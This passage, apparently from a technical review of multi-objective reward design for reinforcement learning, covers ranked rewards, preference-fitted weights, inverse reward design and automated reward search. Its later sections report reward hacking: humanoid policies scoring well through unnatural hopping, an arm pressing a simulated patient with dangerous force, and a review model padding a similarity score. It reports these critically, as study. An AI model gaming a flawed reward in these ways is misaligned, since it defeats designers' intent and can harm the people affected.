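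After a collision, S is 0 and comfort adds nothing. After a quarter of a lap, each comfort requirement the car meets adds 0.25 to the potential, and near the finish each adds almost 1. The designer sets no weights, but the formula still lets comfort make up for lost progress. A completed lap that meets no comfort requirements has a potential of 2, while half a lap that meets all of them has a potential of 4. Comfort also counts for more near the end of the lap, although a passenger would probably want a smooth ride throughout.

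Berducci and colleagues compared the method with expert-written rewards and two weighted sums on five simulated tasks. One weighted sum had equal weights, and the other gave the most weight to safety and the least to comfort. The table shows how often the trained agents reached the goal without breaking a safety requirement.

| Task | Expert reward | Equal weights | Decreasing weights | Hierarchical shaping |
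|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 74% | 69% | 75% | 73% |
| Following another car | 97% | 73% | 81% | 99% |
| Landing a spacecraft | 72% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Two-legged walking | 99% | 40% | 43% | 96% |
| Walking over obstacles | 29% | 3% | 3% | 85% |

The weighted sums did about as well as the hierarchy in two tasks and much worse in the two walking tasks. The hierarchy was the best method or close to it in every task, so it is a good choice for a first training run. But the comparison covers only two sets of weights, and a sweep might have found better ones.

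A second experiment removed the comfort requirements to test their effect. When driving alone, the car with these requirements had a comfortable steering angle 27% of the time, compared with 8% without them, and sent smooth commands 70% of the time, compared with 32%. However, it stayed above the minimum speed only 48% of the time, compared with 89% without them. The order of priority can't settle such conflicts within a class, because all five comfort requirements have the same rank, which amounts to giving them equal weights.

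### What the optimality guarantee covers

Berducci and colleagues state that any policy that is optimal under the shaped reward is also optimal under the base reward, because the differences in potential cancel over an episode, as they do in other potential-based shaping.

However, the base reward has no comfort term and no penalty for a crash beyond the missed goal. Suppose one policy completes 90% of its laps and crashes on the other 10%, while another completes 89% and runs out of time on the other 11%. The base reward ranks the first policy higher, although the second never crashes. If the guarantee holds exactly, the best policy for the shaped reward might not put safety first.

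The guarantee also depends on conditions that the method doesn't fully meet. The potential has to be the same wherever an episode ends, for example zero, and the published definition doesn't include this. For the car, a crash ends at a potential of 0 and a timeout at 1 or more, so crashes do lower the return after all. The guarantee also assumes no discounting, but Berducci and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.99, so the differences no longer cancel completely. About 1% of the potential at each step remains in the return, with later steps discounted further. This may be one reason why the comfort requirements had an effect during the drive. Both departures from the theory probably bring the agent closer to what the designers wanted.

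*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) combines the hierarchy with limits. Each safety requirement becomes a constraint on the probability of breaking it, while the goal and comfort stay in the shaped reward. In the paper's example, a cart balancing a pole has to pass under a hanging obstacle. The cart can get through only by letting the pole lean, which breaks the comfort requirement to keep it nearly upright. A ranking suits this case well because comfort has to give way, and nobody needs to set a penalty weight for each degree of lean.

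This limit applies to a discounted probability, which is easy to misread. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 300 counts for about 5% of its full value, so a limit of 1% would permit a 20% chance of a violation at that step. A designer who means 1% per episode should leave out the discount when checking the limit.

### A ranked driving reward from 2025

The driving reward in *Balancing Progress and Safety* also starts from an order of priority. Abouelazm and colleagues give top priority to events that end a drive, such as a collision, leaving the road or arriving. Traffic rules come next, followed by progress and a new measure of risk on the same level, then driving style (speed and lane position), and finally comfort. The risk measure penalises the car for coming too close to others, given their sizes, speeds and possible braking. Some earlier rankings of driving rules put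 progress last, but Abouelazm and colleagues warn that a learning agent might then never move.

The formula β^(i−1) converts the order into weights, where i is the level and β is 0.25. Progress therefore has a weight of 1, driving style 0.25 and comfort 0.0625. The result is an ordinary weighted sum, in which 16 steps of maximum discomfort offset one step at full speed. The designer chooses one number, β, instead of a weight for each level, but β still fixes the trade-off between every pair of levels.

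The events at the top have their own hand-tuned weight of 50, so the penalty is 25 to 50 points for a collision, depending on the car's speed, and always 50 for leaving the road. If those are the only two options, hitting something at less than full speed gets a smaller penalty than leaving the road, even if the road has an empty verge and the obstacle is a pedestrian. The order of priority doesn't show this because both events are on the same level.

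Abouelazm and colleagues trained cars in the CARLA simulator and tested them at junctions that had no traffic lights and were not used in training. The table compares the full reward with a version without the risk measure.

| Traffic density | Risk measure | Success | Collision | Off the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | 64.0% | 35.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | Yes | 73.1% | 19.6% | 7.3% |
| 1.0 | No | 36.3% | 62.7% | 0.0% |
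| 1.0 | Yes | 48.4% | 38.8% | 12.8% |

The risk measure reduced collisions at both densities, but more cars left the road. In the denser traffic, off-road driving rose by more than half as much as collisions fell. Abouelazm and colleagues call this a necessary trade-off, although the off-road penalty is at least as large as the one for any collision. The risk penalty applies at every step near another vehicle, and a car that keeps away from others to avoid this penalty may drive off the road.

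Both versions used the same ranking and the same β, so the experiment supports the risk measure but doesn't test whether weights derived from a ranking work better than weights set by hand.

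## Learning the weights from people

Weights, limits and rankings all require the designer to state a trade-off. Many people who can't choose a numerical penalty for a hard jolt can still demonstrate how they would drive, or say which of two rides they prefer. A program can infer weights that would explain these demonstrations or preferences. It can also treat the designer's own weights as evidence of what the designer wanted.

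### Weights that explain a demonstration

Inverse reinforcement learning is the search for a reward under which somebody's observed behaviour would be the best available. If the designer has already decided what to measure, only the weights are missing. A typical method has four steps:

1. Guess the weights and train a policy with them.
2. Compare the policy's return on each objective with the demonstrator's.
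3. Raise the weight on objectives where the demonstrator did better, and lower it where the policy did better.
4. Repeat until the returns match.

For safety, this works much like the multiplier in the previous section, with the demonstrator's own safety cost as the limit.

Matching a demonstrator's returns doesn't guarantee the right weights. Suppose the demonstrator drives like Smooth in the running example. Smooth beats Fast if 2 × w_s + w_c is above 3, and it beats Cautious if w_s is less than w_c + 1/3. Setting both weights to 1.2 meets these conditions, but so does a safety weight of 0 with a comfort weight of 4. Someone who cared only about progress and comfort would also drive like Smooth, because that is the gentlest way to make progress.

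On the same road, both pairs of weights produce the same driving. If another road has a shortcut that adds half a unit of progress but causes one extra near-collision, a car with a safety weight of 0 takes it and a car with a weight of 1.2 does not.

The four steps are also slow, because every guess requires training. Lu, Mannion and Mason (2023), in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained one agent that could follow many weights. They recorded its returns at randomly chosen weights, then trained a second network to predict the weights from the returns. This network infers weights from a new demonstration in less than a second.

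In a version of Deep Sea Treasure, the network inferred a weight in the correct interval for all ten treasures, compared with eight or nine for two older methods. But one treasure was the best choice for every treasure weight from 0.51 to 1, and the network inferred 0.75 for it. If the demonstrator's true weight were 0.51, treasure would be worth about as much as time, but the inferred weight would make it worth three times as much. The network was trained to minimise squared error, so its estimate tends towards the middle of the interval of weights that fit.

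The network did worse on a task with six weights, in which an agent collected coloured items alongside another agent and one weight was on the other agent's success. It estimated nearly identical weights for three demonstrators with different preferences, whom Lu and colleagues call cooperative, fair and generous. The cooperative demonstrator's weight on red items was 0.30, but the network estimated 0.07.

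All the demonstrators were trained agents, and the imperfect ones just took one or two unnecessary steps. People make other kinds of mistakes, so these results don't show how well the method would work with human drivers.

### Weights that explain choices

Comparisons are easier to collect than demonstrations, because a passenger can compare two rides without being able to drive. The usual way to turn comparisons into weights is the Bradley–Terry model. If U_A and U_B are the weighted totals of two outcomes, the probability that a person prefers A is

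P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U_A − U_B)))

When two options have equal totals, the probability of choosing either one is 50%. If one option leads by one unit, the probability of choosing it is 73%, and if it leads by three units, 95%. The weights are then estimated by finding the values that make the observed choices most probable.

Suppose 100 people compare Smooth with Cautious, and 73 prefer Cautious. If the comfort weight is known to be 1, Cautious leads by 1.5 × w_s − 2. A 73% share corresponds to a lead of 1, so w_s is 2. If only 60 people preferred Cautious, w_s would be about 1.6. If all 100 preferred it, the fit would keep improving as w_s rose, so the designer would have to set a maximum or start from a range of plausible values.

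When both weights are unknown, one comparison is not enough to determine them. The 73 votes imply only that w_s is larger than w_c by 1, so weights of 2 and 1 fit as well as weights of 1.5 and 0.5. A vote between Fast and Smooth would help distinguish these pairs, because 12% of people would choose Fast under the first pair and 38% under the second.

The votes also depend on how consistently people choose. If a lead of only half a unit were enough to win 73% of the votes, the same result would imply a w_s of 1.67 instead of 2. With enough different comparisons, the designer can estimate this consistency along with the weights. (The trajectory alignment coefficient uses similar judgements, but only to test weights that someone has already chosen.)

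### Votes on peer reviews

In *REMOR*, Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025) compared equal and fitted weights by training two versions of a 7-billion-parameter language model to review scientific papers. They used GRPO with nine measures of a review. Eight were the shares of sentences that contained, for example, criticism, praise or suggestions. The ninth was METEOR, a score for how closely the review's wording overlaps with the paper's. REMOR-U was trained with equal weights on all nine measures, and REMOR-H with weights fitted to 130 human votes between pairs of reviews.

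An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit gave five measures negative weights, including criticism, examples and praise. Taechoyotin and Acuna considered negative weights "not qualitatively sensible", since they would train the model to avoid things that a good review should contain, so they used a version of Bradley–Terry that allowed ties and ruled out negative weights. The nine weights, scaled to add up to 9, were 8.67 for METEOR, 0.16 for suggestions, 0.11 for importance and relevance, and 0.01 for each of the other six, a minimum that kept them from dropping out.

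The fit was not very reliable. Its F1 score on votes held back for testing was only 0.57 out of 1. The weight on importance and relevance was negative in the ordinary fit and positive in the final one, so 130 votes may be too few to settle even its sign. METEOR's large weight is partly due to its small scale. Human reviews averaged only 0.026 on it, compared with more than 0.2 on some of the sentence measures.

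The table shows the average results on about 5,500 papers.

| | Human reviews | REMOR-U | REMOR-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total with equal weights | 1.65 | 3.88 | 2.61 |
| Total with fitted weights | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Sentences with criticism | 21% | 31% | 17% |
| Sentences with suggestions | 18% | 55% | 38% |
| METEOR score | 0.026 | 0.034 | 0.063 |

Each model did best on the reward it was trained on, so comparing total rewards can't show which model writes better reviews. When Taechoyotin and Acuna read samples, they preferred REMOR-U because REMOR-H's reviews were often too long and repetitive, which they attribute to METEOR's heavy weight. Voters may have preferred reviews that engaged closely with the paper, and such reviews also share more of its wording. But a model can raise its METEOR score by repeating the paper's words without engaging with its content. As with Dawes's formulas,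 weights that predict well among existing cases can fail once an algorithm searches for the highest score.

This is only weak evidence for equal weights. The researchers judged the samples themselves and acknowledge that experts should compare the reviews without knowing which model wrote them. They had also used the equal-weight reward to select the training examples for both models, which may have favoured REMOR-U.

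Whether to allow negative weights is a value judgement. A negative weight on collisions would reward the car for crashing, so ruling it out is sensible. But Taechoyotin and Acuna think voters may really have disliked criticism. If so, the constraint replaced the voters' preferences with the researchers' view of a good review. That may be the right decision, but it makes their name for the fitted weights, "human-aligned", a little misleading.

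### The designer's weights as evidence

A designer who tunes weights by trial and error usually stops when the behaviour looks right in the situations tested. The final weights contain some information about what the designer wants in those situations, but may contain none about situations that never came up. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turned this into a method of inference. They assume that a designer is more likely to write weights that produce good behaviour in the test environment:

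P(written weights | true weights) ∝ exp(β × true return of the resulting behaviour)

The "true return" is the return under the weights the designer really wants, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing weights. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible set of true weights.

Suppose the designer wrote a safety weight of 1.2 and a comfort weight of 1, and the car learned to drive like Smooth. For simplicity, assume that the designer was choosing between three settings, one for each policy, and that β is 1. The designer would pick the setting for Smooth with a probability of 40% if the true safety weight is 1.1 or 1.3, but only 8% if it is 3. If all three weights seemed equally plausible beforehand, the probabilities of 1.1, 1.3 and 3 are now about 45%, 46% and 9%.

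This calculation uses only the behaviour that the weights produce, so a designer who wrote 1.05 or 1.3 instead of 1.2 would have provided the same evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can therefore approximate their method with inverse reinforcement learning, by training a policy on the written weights and treating its behaviour as a demonstration by the designer. A larger β has the same effect as more such demonstrations.

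"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in Lavaland, a grid where a robot has to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The designer's map contained no lava, but 5% of the test map did. A robot that followed the written reward literally could drive through the lava, since nothing penalised it. With inverse reward design, the robot took into account that any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour on the first map. It planned for the least favourable of the plausible weights and went around the lava.

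The method also helped when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements of each square. It worked less well when a classifier first sorted the squares into grass, dirt and target. The robot modelled in the inference then planned using those labels, which made it harder to find weights on the raw measurements that matched its behaviour and to estimate their uncertainty.

A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold in an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Its behavior also depends on which outcome is scored as zero. If staying parked scores zero under all weights, a car that plans for the worst case will leave only if driving scores above zero under every plausible set of weights, so a single plausible set with a very high safety weight could keep it parked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect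 that asking the designer further questions will be essential.

### Tuning one environment at a time

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) used the same kind of inference to make tuning easier. Designers usually look for one set of weights that works in every test environment, and a change that improves behavior in one environment often worsens it in another. Ratner and colleagues instead let people choose separate weights for each environment. Their program looked for true weights that would explain all the choices, multiplying the probabilities from the separate environments.

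If Smooth is the right behaviour on one road, the safety weight must be between 1 and 4/3 when the comfort weight is 1. If the right behaviour on a second road requires a safety weight between 1.2 and 2, only values between 1.2 and 4/3 fit both. The program can find this overlap even if the designer writes 1.1 for the first road and 1.8 for the second.

In the first study, 30 people recruited online used sliders to set weights for a robot crossing five small grids. In the second, 60 people set four weights for a simulated robot arm, which had to keep suitable distances from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Everyone tried both ways of tuning. Ratner and colleagues showed participants the desired path, asked them to find weights that reproduced it, then tested those weights in new environments.

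On average, people took 51.4% less time to tune the weights for each environment separately than for all of them together, and their ratings of ease of use were 84.6% higher. Separate tuning also led to 69.8% lower regret, the return lost compared with the best possible behaviour, in the new environments. Its regret was still lower when Ratner and colleagues also applied the inference to the weights that people had tuned for all environments together, so the inference alone didn't explain the advantage.

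They then ran three more studies on grids, with 80 people in each, to find out when the advantage disappears. Across the three studies, separate tuning took 25.7% less time and had 43.6% lower regret. Separate tuning worked best when each grid contained three or four of the five types of terrain. With only two types, the trade-offs were easy either way, and with all five, each grid was about as hard to tune as the whole set. Separate tuning saved a significant amount of time with five grids but not with three, seven or nine, although regret was still lower.

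The studies also showed that people found suitable weights quickly when many different weights produced the desired path, but those weights worked less well on new grids. The task took longer when few weights produced the path, but it revealed more about the true weights. A designer should therefore be wary of a test environment where almost any weights work.

Participants could see the desired path, so the studies tested only whether people can find weights for a known behaviour. In a real project, it is often harder to know what behaviour you want, which the studies did not test.

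### Letting the program choose the tests

The designer still has to decide which environments to test. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) uses a program to propose them. After each round, the program samples weights that could explain the designer's choices so far. It then proposes the environment where the designer's next choice is expected to narrow down these weights the most, and the designer revises the weights for that environment.

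In the test task, a simulated car had to move into the leftmost lane past other cars and traffic cones, and its reward had six terms. With simulated designers, the weights improved faster in the proposed environments than in random ones or the most crowded ones. Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution then tuned the reward for four rounds with each method. He and Dragan counted seven kinds of bad behaviour, such as colliding, leaving the track and stopping, and the proposed environments led to the fewest instances on average.

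Some of these environments looked easy. In one, the car crashed into one of only two other vehicles on the road. In others, the car nearly crashed without breaking any of the seven rules, so a search for rule violations would have missed these environments.

The method needs a simulator that can generate realistic situations. In every round, it has to plan a drive for each sampled set of weights in each candidate environment. This was feasible for a simplified car with a fast planner, but it would be far too slow if each combination required a full training run.

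### Training first and choosing afterwards

Designers can also train policies for many weights and let people choose from the results, as Hayes and colleagues recommend. They can store separate policies or train a single network that takes the weights as an input. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* compared both in the game Minecart, where a cart mines two kinds of ore and uses fuel. The weights represent prices, and seven regions of the weight space each have a different best policy.

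The weight-conditioned network predicts a separate return for each objective, then applies the current weights to choose an action. During training, every experience updated the network for both the current weights and a randomly chosen earlier set, so that it would retain old policies. The table shows the average regret per episode near the end of training. All three methods also used a memory that kept a varied set of past episodes.

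| Method | Weights change rarely | Weights change often |
|---|---|---|
| One network, without weights as an input | 0.207 | 0.319 |
| Separate networks for different weights | 0.063 | 0.709 |
| One network, with weights as an input | 0.068 | 0.064 |

Separate networks did well only when each had enough time to train. The weight-conditioned network did well whether or not training time was limited, and it doesn't need more memory as the number of policies grows. However, its training has to cover many weights that users may never choose, and it can behave poorly at some settings even when its average performance is good.

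Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, applied the idea to a car in the CARLA simulator. Passengers can set weights for speed, comfort, efficiency and aggressiveness, and the car adapts without retraining. They cannot change the weight of the core reward, which covers collisions, lane keeping and progress. Training took a million steps, with new random weights for each episode.

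The settings mostly had the intended effects. Raising the speed weight made the car faster, raising the comfort weight reduced jerk, and raising the aggressiveness weight increased both acceleration and jerk. Surmann and colleagues also report that the car kept avoiding collisions and completing its routes as the preferences changed.

The car can become less safe even when the safety weight stays fixed. In the running example, raising only the comfort weight by 5% quadrupled the safety cost. A designer who lets passengers adjust the driving style therefore has to measure the collision rate across the whole range of settings.

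Passengers can judge whether a ride feels smooth or slow, but they cannot judge rare dangers from experience. A car that crashes once in 1,000 trips has a 90% chance of completing 100 trips without a crash. For a car that crashes once in 10,000 trips, the chance is 99%. Most passengers would notice no difference, and might choose the more dangerous car if it were faster. People outside the car share the risk but have no say in the choice. It is safer for the designer to remove every policy that exceeds a safety limit and let passengers choose from the rest.

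### When the inferred weights are wrong

More data can average out random errors in people's choices, but not systematic ones. If voters pay too little attention to the range of a measure, as people did in the weighting experiments described earlier, the estimated weight will be wrong no matter how many votes are collected.

The cases people see also limit what can be learned from their votes. If the two rides in each comparison always have the same safety cost, that cost cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula, so the votes contain no information about the safety weight. The voters in the REMOR experiment compared existing reviews, so they may never have seen reviews as repetitive as those the trained model later wrote. After training, a designer should show people the new behaviour, collect more votes and fit the weights again.

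Leaving a measure out of the reward can distort the weights on the others. Suppose people dislike cars that pass close to cyclists, which Smooth does and Cautious does not, but the reward doesn't measure this. If the true safety weight is 1.5 and giving cyclists room is worth another 0.75 units, Cautious leads Smooth by one unit and gets 73% of the votes. The fit then gives a safety weight of 2, as in the earlier example. On a road without cyclists, the car would be more cautious than people want, and on a busy cycle route it might still pass too close.

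He and Dragan's method lets the designer add a missing measure later. The program then calculates the new measure for all the earlier environments and infers the weights again from every choice so far. But someone first has to notice that the measure is missing, so it helps to ask people why they preferred one ride to another.

Because several sets of weights usually fit the data, the designer should keep a range of them and not just the best estimate. If policies trained with weights from opposite ends of the range behave differently on a new road, people can compare those two policies next.

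## Letting an algorithm adjust the weights

Instead of retuning weights by hand, a designer can have a program adjust them. Some programs change the weights while a policy is training. Others inspect the trained policy, rewrite the reward and train again, as a human does in the tuning loop. The multipliers described earlier also change during training, but they move until the policy meets a limit the designer has stated. The programs below adjust weights to speed up learning or raise a score, so the resulting numbers don't mean the same thing as those multipliers.

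### Weights that follow the gradients

Rewards in the same training run often improve at different speeds, so a fixed weight keeps directing training toward a reward that has little room left to improve. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained a language model to solve mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. An answer counted as clear if it contained explicit steps marked by words such as "first" and "second". When they trained on one reward at a time, conciseness peaked at about step 165 and clarity only after step 240.

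Their main method uses gradients. The gradient of objective i, written g_i, lists how much a small change in each of the model's parameters would improve that objective. At every training step, the program computes

I_i = g_i · (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_K)

new w_i = old w_i × exp(η × I_i / μ)

and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, K is the number of objectives, and η and μ control the speed of adjustment. An objective gains weight if its own gradient is large, which suggests that it still has room to improve, and if improving it also improves the others.

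Suppose a car's policy has two parameters, and the gradients are (2, 0) for progress, (−1, 1) for safety and (0, 0.5) for comfort. Their sum is (1, 1.5), so I is 2 for progress, 0.5 for safety and 0.75 for comfort. If the weights start equal and η/μ is 0.1, they become 0.36, 0.31 and 0.32. Safety loses the most weight because making the car safer slows it down, even though that conflict is the reason to have a safety weight.

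This happens because the rule is derived to choose the weights that will most improve the unweighted sum of the objectives after the next step. The goal of the adjustment now weights the objectives equally, as the reward did before, so their units matter just as much. Lu and colleagues motivate their method by noting that fixed weights cannot reach policies in concave parts of the Pareto front. But equal fixed weights could also select any policy that maximises the unweighted sum, so any advantage must come from how training reaches that policy.

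They also prove that the ratio of two weights stays bounded, provided the adjustments shrink over time. With three objectives, gradients of length at most 1, and values of η/μ that sum to 1 over the run, the ratio could still grow by a factor of up to e^2.25, or about 9.5.

The table compares adjusted weights with equal fixed weights under three training algorithms. Each cell gives accuracy, answer length in tokens and clarity, averaged over the checkpoints on the run's Pareto front.

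| Algorithm | Equal fixed weights | Adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.0%, 861, 0.960 | 83.6%, 650, 0.980 |
| REINFORCE | 76.0%, 1,336, 0.850 | 80.2%, 1,202, 0.868 |
| RLOO | 82.0%, 847, 0.937 | 82.0%, 701, 0.980 |

Two other fixed settings, with 50% or 25% of the weight on accuracy, did about as well as equal weights under GRPO and REINFORCE. Under RLOO, the 25% setting reached 83.0% accuracy, slightly more than the adjusted weights did.

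Some of the advantage may come from the training settings. For this experiment, Lu and colleagues varied the learning rate on a schedule and switched off two standard safeguards against large updates. In another experiment, with a constant learning rate and the safeguards on, GRPO with a fixed accuracy weight of 25% reached 83.7% accuracy, 650 tokens and a clarity of 0.970, almost the same as with adjusted weights. On other datasets and models, Lu and colleagues did find that adjusted weights gave better trade-offs than fixed weights when both used a constant learning rate. Gains were limited for two models that lost accuracy whenever their answers became shorter. With such models, the designer has the most need to decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter answer.

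During training, the weight on conciseness fell from a third to about 0.2, yet the answers ended up shorter than with a fixed weight of a third. The 0.2 mostly reflects how easily the model learned to be brief, so it doesn't measure the value of a short answer.

Lu and colleagues' second method keeps the designer's exchange rates and multiplies the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which rises when the latest checkpoint extends the Pareto front. Under the GRPO formula given earlier, a factor common to every answer cancels out, so the method should have no effect. With it, however, answers averaged 619 tokens instead of 701 in one setting and 731 instead of 650 in another. If the software used the standard formula, runs that differ only by chance can be 80 tokens apart. The gap of about 200 tokens in the table is larger than that, but the smaller differences may be due to chance.

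### Weights that follow a target

Qian and colleagues used a cheaper rule for JudgePanel, their model that grades other models' answers. JudgePanel writes out a discussion among several evaluators before giving its verdict. It earns rewards for a correct verdict, a useful discussion, efficiency (discussing only when that helps) and the right format. Each reward has a target, and every five steps the program computes

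gap = target − average reward

proposed weight = old weight × (1 + α × gap)

new weight = 0.3 × old weight + 0.7 × proposed weight

The setting α is 0.5 for a reward below its target and 0.1 for one above it, so weights rise faster than they fall. The program also keeps each proposed weight within fixed bounds.

The weight on correct verdicts starts at 5, and the target reward is 0.95. If the average reward is 0.75, the first update raises the weight to 5.35. If the average reward stays there, the weight nearly reaches its upper bound of 10 after 11 updates, or 55 steps. The designer therefore still sets the final weight by hand when the model cannot reach the target, because the weight ends at the upper bound the designer chose.

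Weights fall much more slowly than they rise. The format reward has a target of 0.99, so if its maximum is 1, it can exceed the target by only 0.01, and each update then lowers its weight by less than a tenth of a percent. If the reward levels off at 0.97, still below the target, its weight keeps rising. The emphasis therefore shifts mainly because the lagging rewards gain weight.

Qian and colleagues compared adaptive and fixed weights on two tests of how often a judge picks the better answer.

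| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, fixed weights | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| GRPO, adaptive weights | 90.0% | 85.6% |
| GDPO, fixed weights | 89.7% | 85.0% |
| GDPO, adaptive weights | 91.3% | 87.5% |

Adaptive weights did better than fixed weights in all four comparisons, but each comparison included only one set of fixed weights. A sweep might have found a better set.

The gradient rule and the target rule can move the same weight in opposite directions. If accuracy is far below its target and the model has stopped making progress on it, the gradient for accuracy is close to zero. The gradient rule then shifts weight to objectives that are still improving, while the target rule keeps adding weight to accuracy, and neither adjustment depends on how much accuracy is worth.

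Such formulas can easily go wrong with penalties, as an older rule from work on recommendation systems shows. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Explanations for Recommendation with Rating and Feature via Maximizing Mutual Information*, based each weight on the reward's previous value divided by its latest value. A positive reward that falls from 2 to 1 has a ratio of 2 and gains weight, as intended, but a penalty that worsens from −1 to −2 has a ratio of 0.5 and loses weight. One of their three rewards, for staying close to the original model, is never positive, so the published formula lowers that reward's weight when it gets worse. The generated explanations still mentioned the required feature more often with the rule (85%) than without it (80%), and fixed weights were good enough for the paper's other task.

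### Rewriting the reward between training runs

Before language models could write code, researchers were already automating the outer loop with exhaustive search, evolutionary search or large-scale tuning of the weights. Ma and colleagues' 2023 system, Eureka, automates it with a language model. The model takes a description of the task and the simulator's source code, then writes a batch of reward functions as short programs. Eureka trains a policy with each, keeps the reward whose policy scores best on the task, and gives the model a record of how each term of that reward changed during training. The model then writes the next batch.

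*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, gives an example in which a robot arm has to press a button. In one round, the same model generated eight rewards from the same instructions. The best led to 89% success and the worst to 0%.

The paper's benchmark, BIRD, compares such systems on equal terms. The researchers tested six published methods, including Eureka, on 21 simulated robot tasks. The language model Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. Five of the methods trained 40 policies per search, in five rounds of eight, while the sixth trained only four. REvolve, which keeps several groups of rewards and recombines them, did best on three of the four sets of tasks, and no other method consistently beat the rest.

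The researchers then tested 30 design choices, such as giving the language model tips on reward design or generating fewer rewards in later rounds. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that earned the highest return under its own reward, not the last version
- summarising the feedback for the language model
- scoring candidates by task success
- showing the model the last four turns of its conversation

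Chance alone would produce about one apparent benefit in 30 tests at the usual 95% level. The researchers also changed one existing method step by step, trying 24 configurations on four tasks. The resulting method and a close variant ranked first and second overall, even when the ranking excluded the tasks used to develop them.

Later rounds brought smaller gains. The researchers think this is because most of the generated rewards are weighted sums, and the language model mainly retunes the coefficients after the first round. Much of this automated search is therefore the weight-tuning loop at a larger scale. Feedback still helped on some hard tasks. Trying 16 rewards over several rounds worked better than trying 16 in a single batch on three of ten robot-arm tasks, and made little difference on most of the others.

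The searches also did not converge on the reward that came with each task. The researchers measured the distance between rewards on a scale where 0 means two rewards lead to the same best policies and about 0.7 means they are unrelated. On the robot-arm tasks, three of the four methods measured stayed at about 0.2 and the other at about 0.3. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in one of 40 combinations of method and task and rose in ten. It had almost no correlation with how well the policies scored. The searches found rewards that are good to learn from, and these need not resemble the reward that defines the task.

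### High scores and bad behaviour

Two of the researchers watched 257 video clips of trained policies and rated how fully each policy completed its task. For most clips, they also rated whether it did so in a natural way. Their completion ratings agreed well with the benchmark scores on the robot-arm tasks (a rank correlation of 0.78) but poorly on tasks with a humanoid robot (0.26) or a robot assisting a patient (0.36).

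Nine of the 67 humanoid policies in the clips earned more than 75% of the available reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two simple policies that the researchers wrote by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, earned about as much. The fault was therefore in the benchmark's reward, not in the training.

In another task, a robot arm had to scratch a simulated patient's itch. One policy scored well on the benchmark's reward, but it once pressed the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The reward already included terms for contact force, so either their formula or their weights let the policy offset a dangerous push with reward earned elsewhere. The policy scored poorly on a separate reward, based on human preferences, that came with the same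 set of tasks.

The ratings are weak evidence about what people in general would accept, because there were only two raters, and both co-wrote the paper and knew the purpose of the study. They agreed much less on naturalness than on completion. The force, however, was measured in the simulator and does not depend on the ratings.

Replacing the benchmark score with an automated judge may not solve the problem. Claude Opus 5 also rated clips, and for high-scoring policies its ratings were almost twice as far from the benchmark score as the human ratings. The numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, the judge is least reliable when choosing among the best candidates. Some camera angles also hid the outcome the judge was supposed to assess, and the researchers noticed this only when they looked at the clips themselves.

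### Weights for learning and weights for value

*A Bird's-Eye View* traces the underlying distinction to Singh, Lewis and Barto, who in 2009 separated the reward an agent learns from and the "fitness" by which the designer judges the result. The outer loop searches for

the reward R that maximises the expected value of F(policy trained on R)

where F is the fitness, such as a benchmark score. The weights inside R are tools for learning. Any judgement about what one objective is worth in terms of another has to be in F.

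In the car example, suppose the designer starts with a safety weight of 1.2 and a comfort weight of 1, which produce Smooth, and lets a program retune the safety weight. If F is the goal return alone, the program will lower the weight below 1 to get Fast, which makes more progress. The safety cost doubles from 2 to 4, though the reward still contains a safety penalty that looks reasonable. If F is the weighted sum from the swing-weighting example, with weights of 2 and 0.5, the program will choose Cautious. Any safety weight between 4/3 and 8 produces that policy, so the search might stop at 1.5 or 6, even though the designer's exchange rate is still 2.

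With JudgePanel, the designer's judgement went into the targets and bounds. The designer had to choose 16 numbers instead of four fixed weights: four starting weights, four targets, two pairs of bounds and four settings for the speed of adjustment. Some of these are easier to choose than a weight. A target of 95% for correct verdicts is easy to understand, but nothing in the rule specifies how much discussion quality the designer would give up to reach it.

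One argument for letting an algorithm adjust the weights is that hand-tuned weights rarely express the designer's values either. Most designers find them by trial and error, and the results can overfit to one training setup. A program can test more candidates in the same way and record every step. If a reliable outside test exists, as it does for mathematics answers or a judge's verdicts, the designer can choose the policy by that test and ignore the weights that produced it. Booth and colleagues also recommend separating the training reward from the statement of the task.

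A designer can check a fixed weight by turning it into an exchange rate, calculating the indifference point and showing both to someone who might object. Weights that change every few steps give no single exchange rate to check, and their last values describe only the end of training. A multiplier has a clearer meaning, because once it settles it gives the rate at which reward would rise if a limit that somebody chose were loosened slightly.

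Automation also gives people fewer chances to notice mistakes. Someone who retunes weights by hand watches the policies along the way and may realise that nobody has penalised hard contact, whereas a program given only a score will keep whatever raises it. The BIRD researchers expect the gap between scores and natural behaviour to widen as search methods improve, unless naturalness becomes part of the score or the feedback. They have not tested this, but it fits the earlier finding by Pan and colleagues that more capable agents often exploit a flawed reward more thoroughly.

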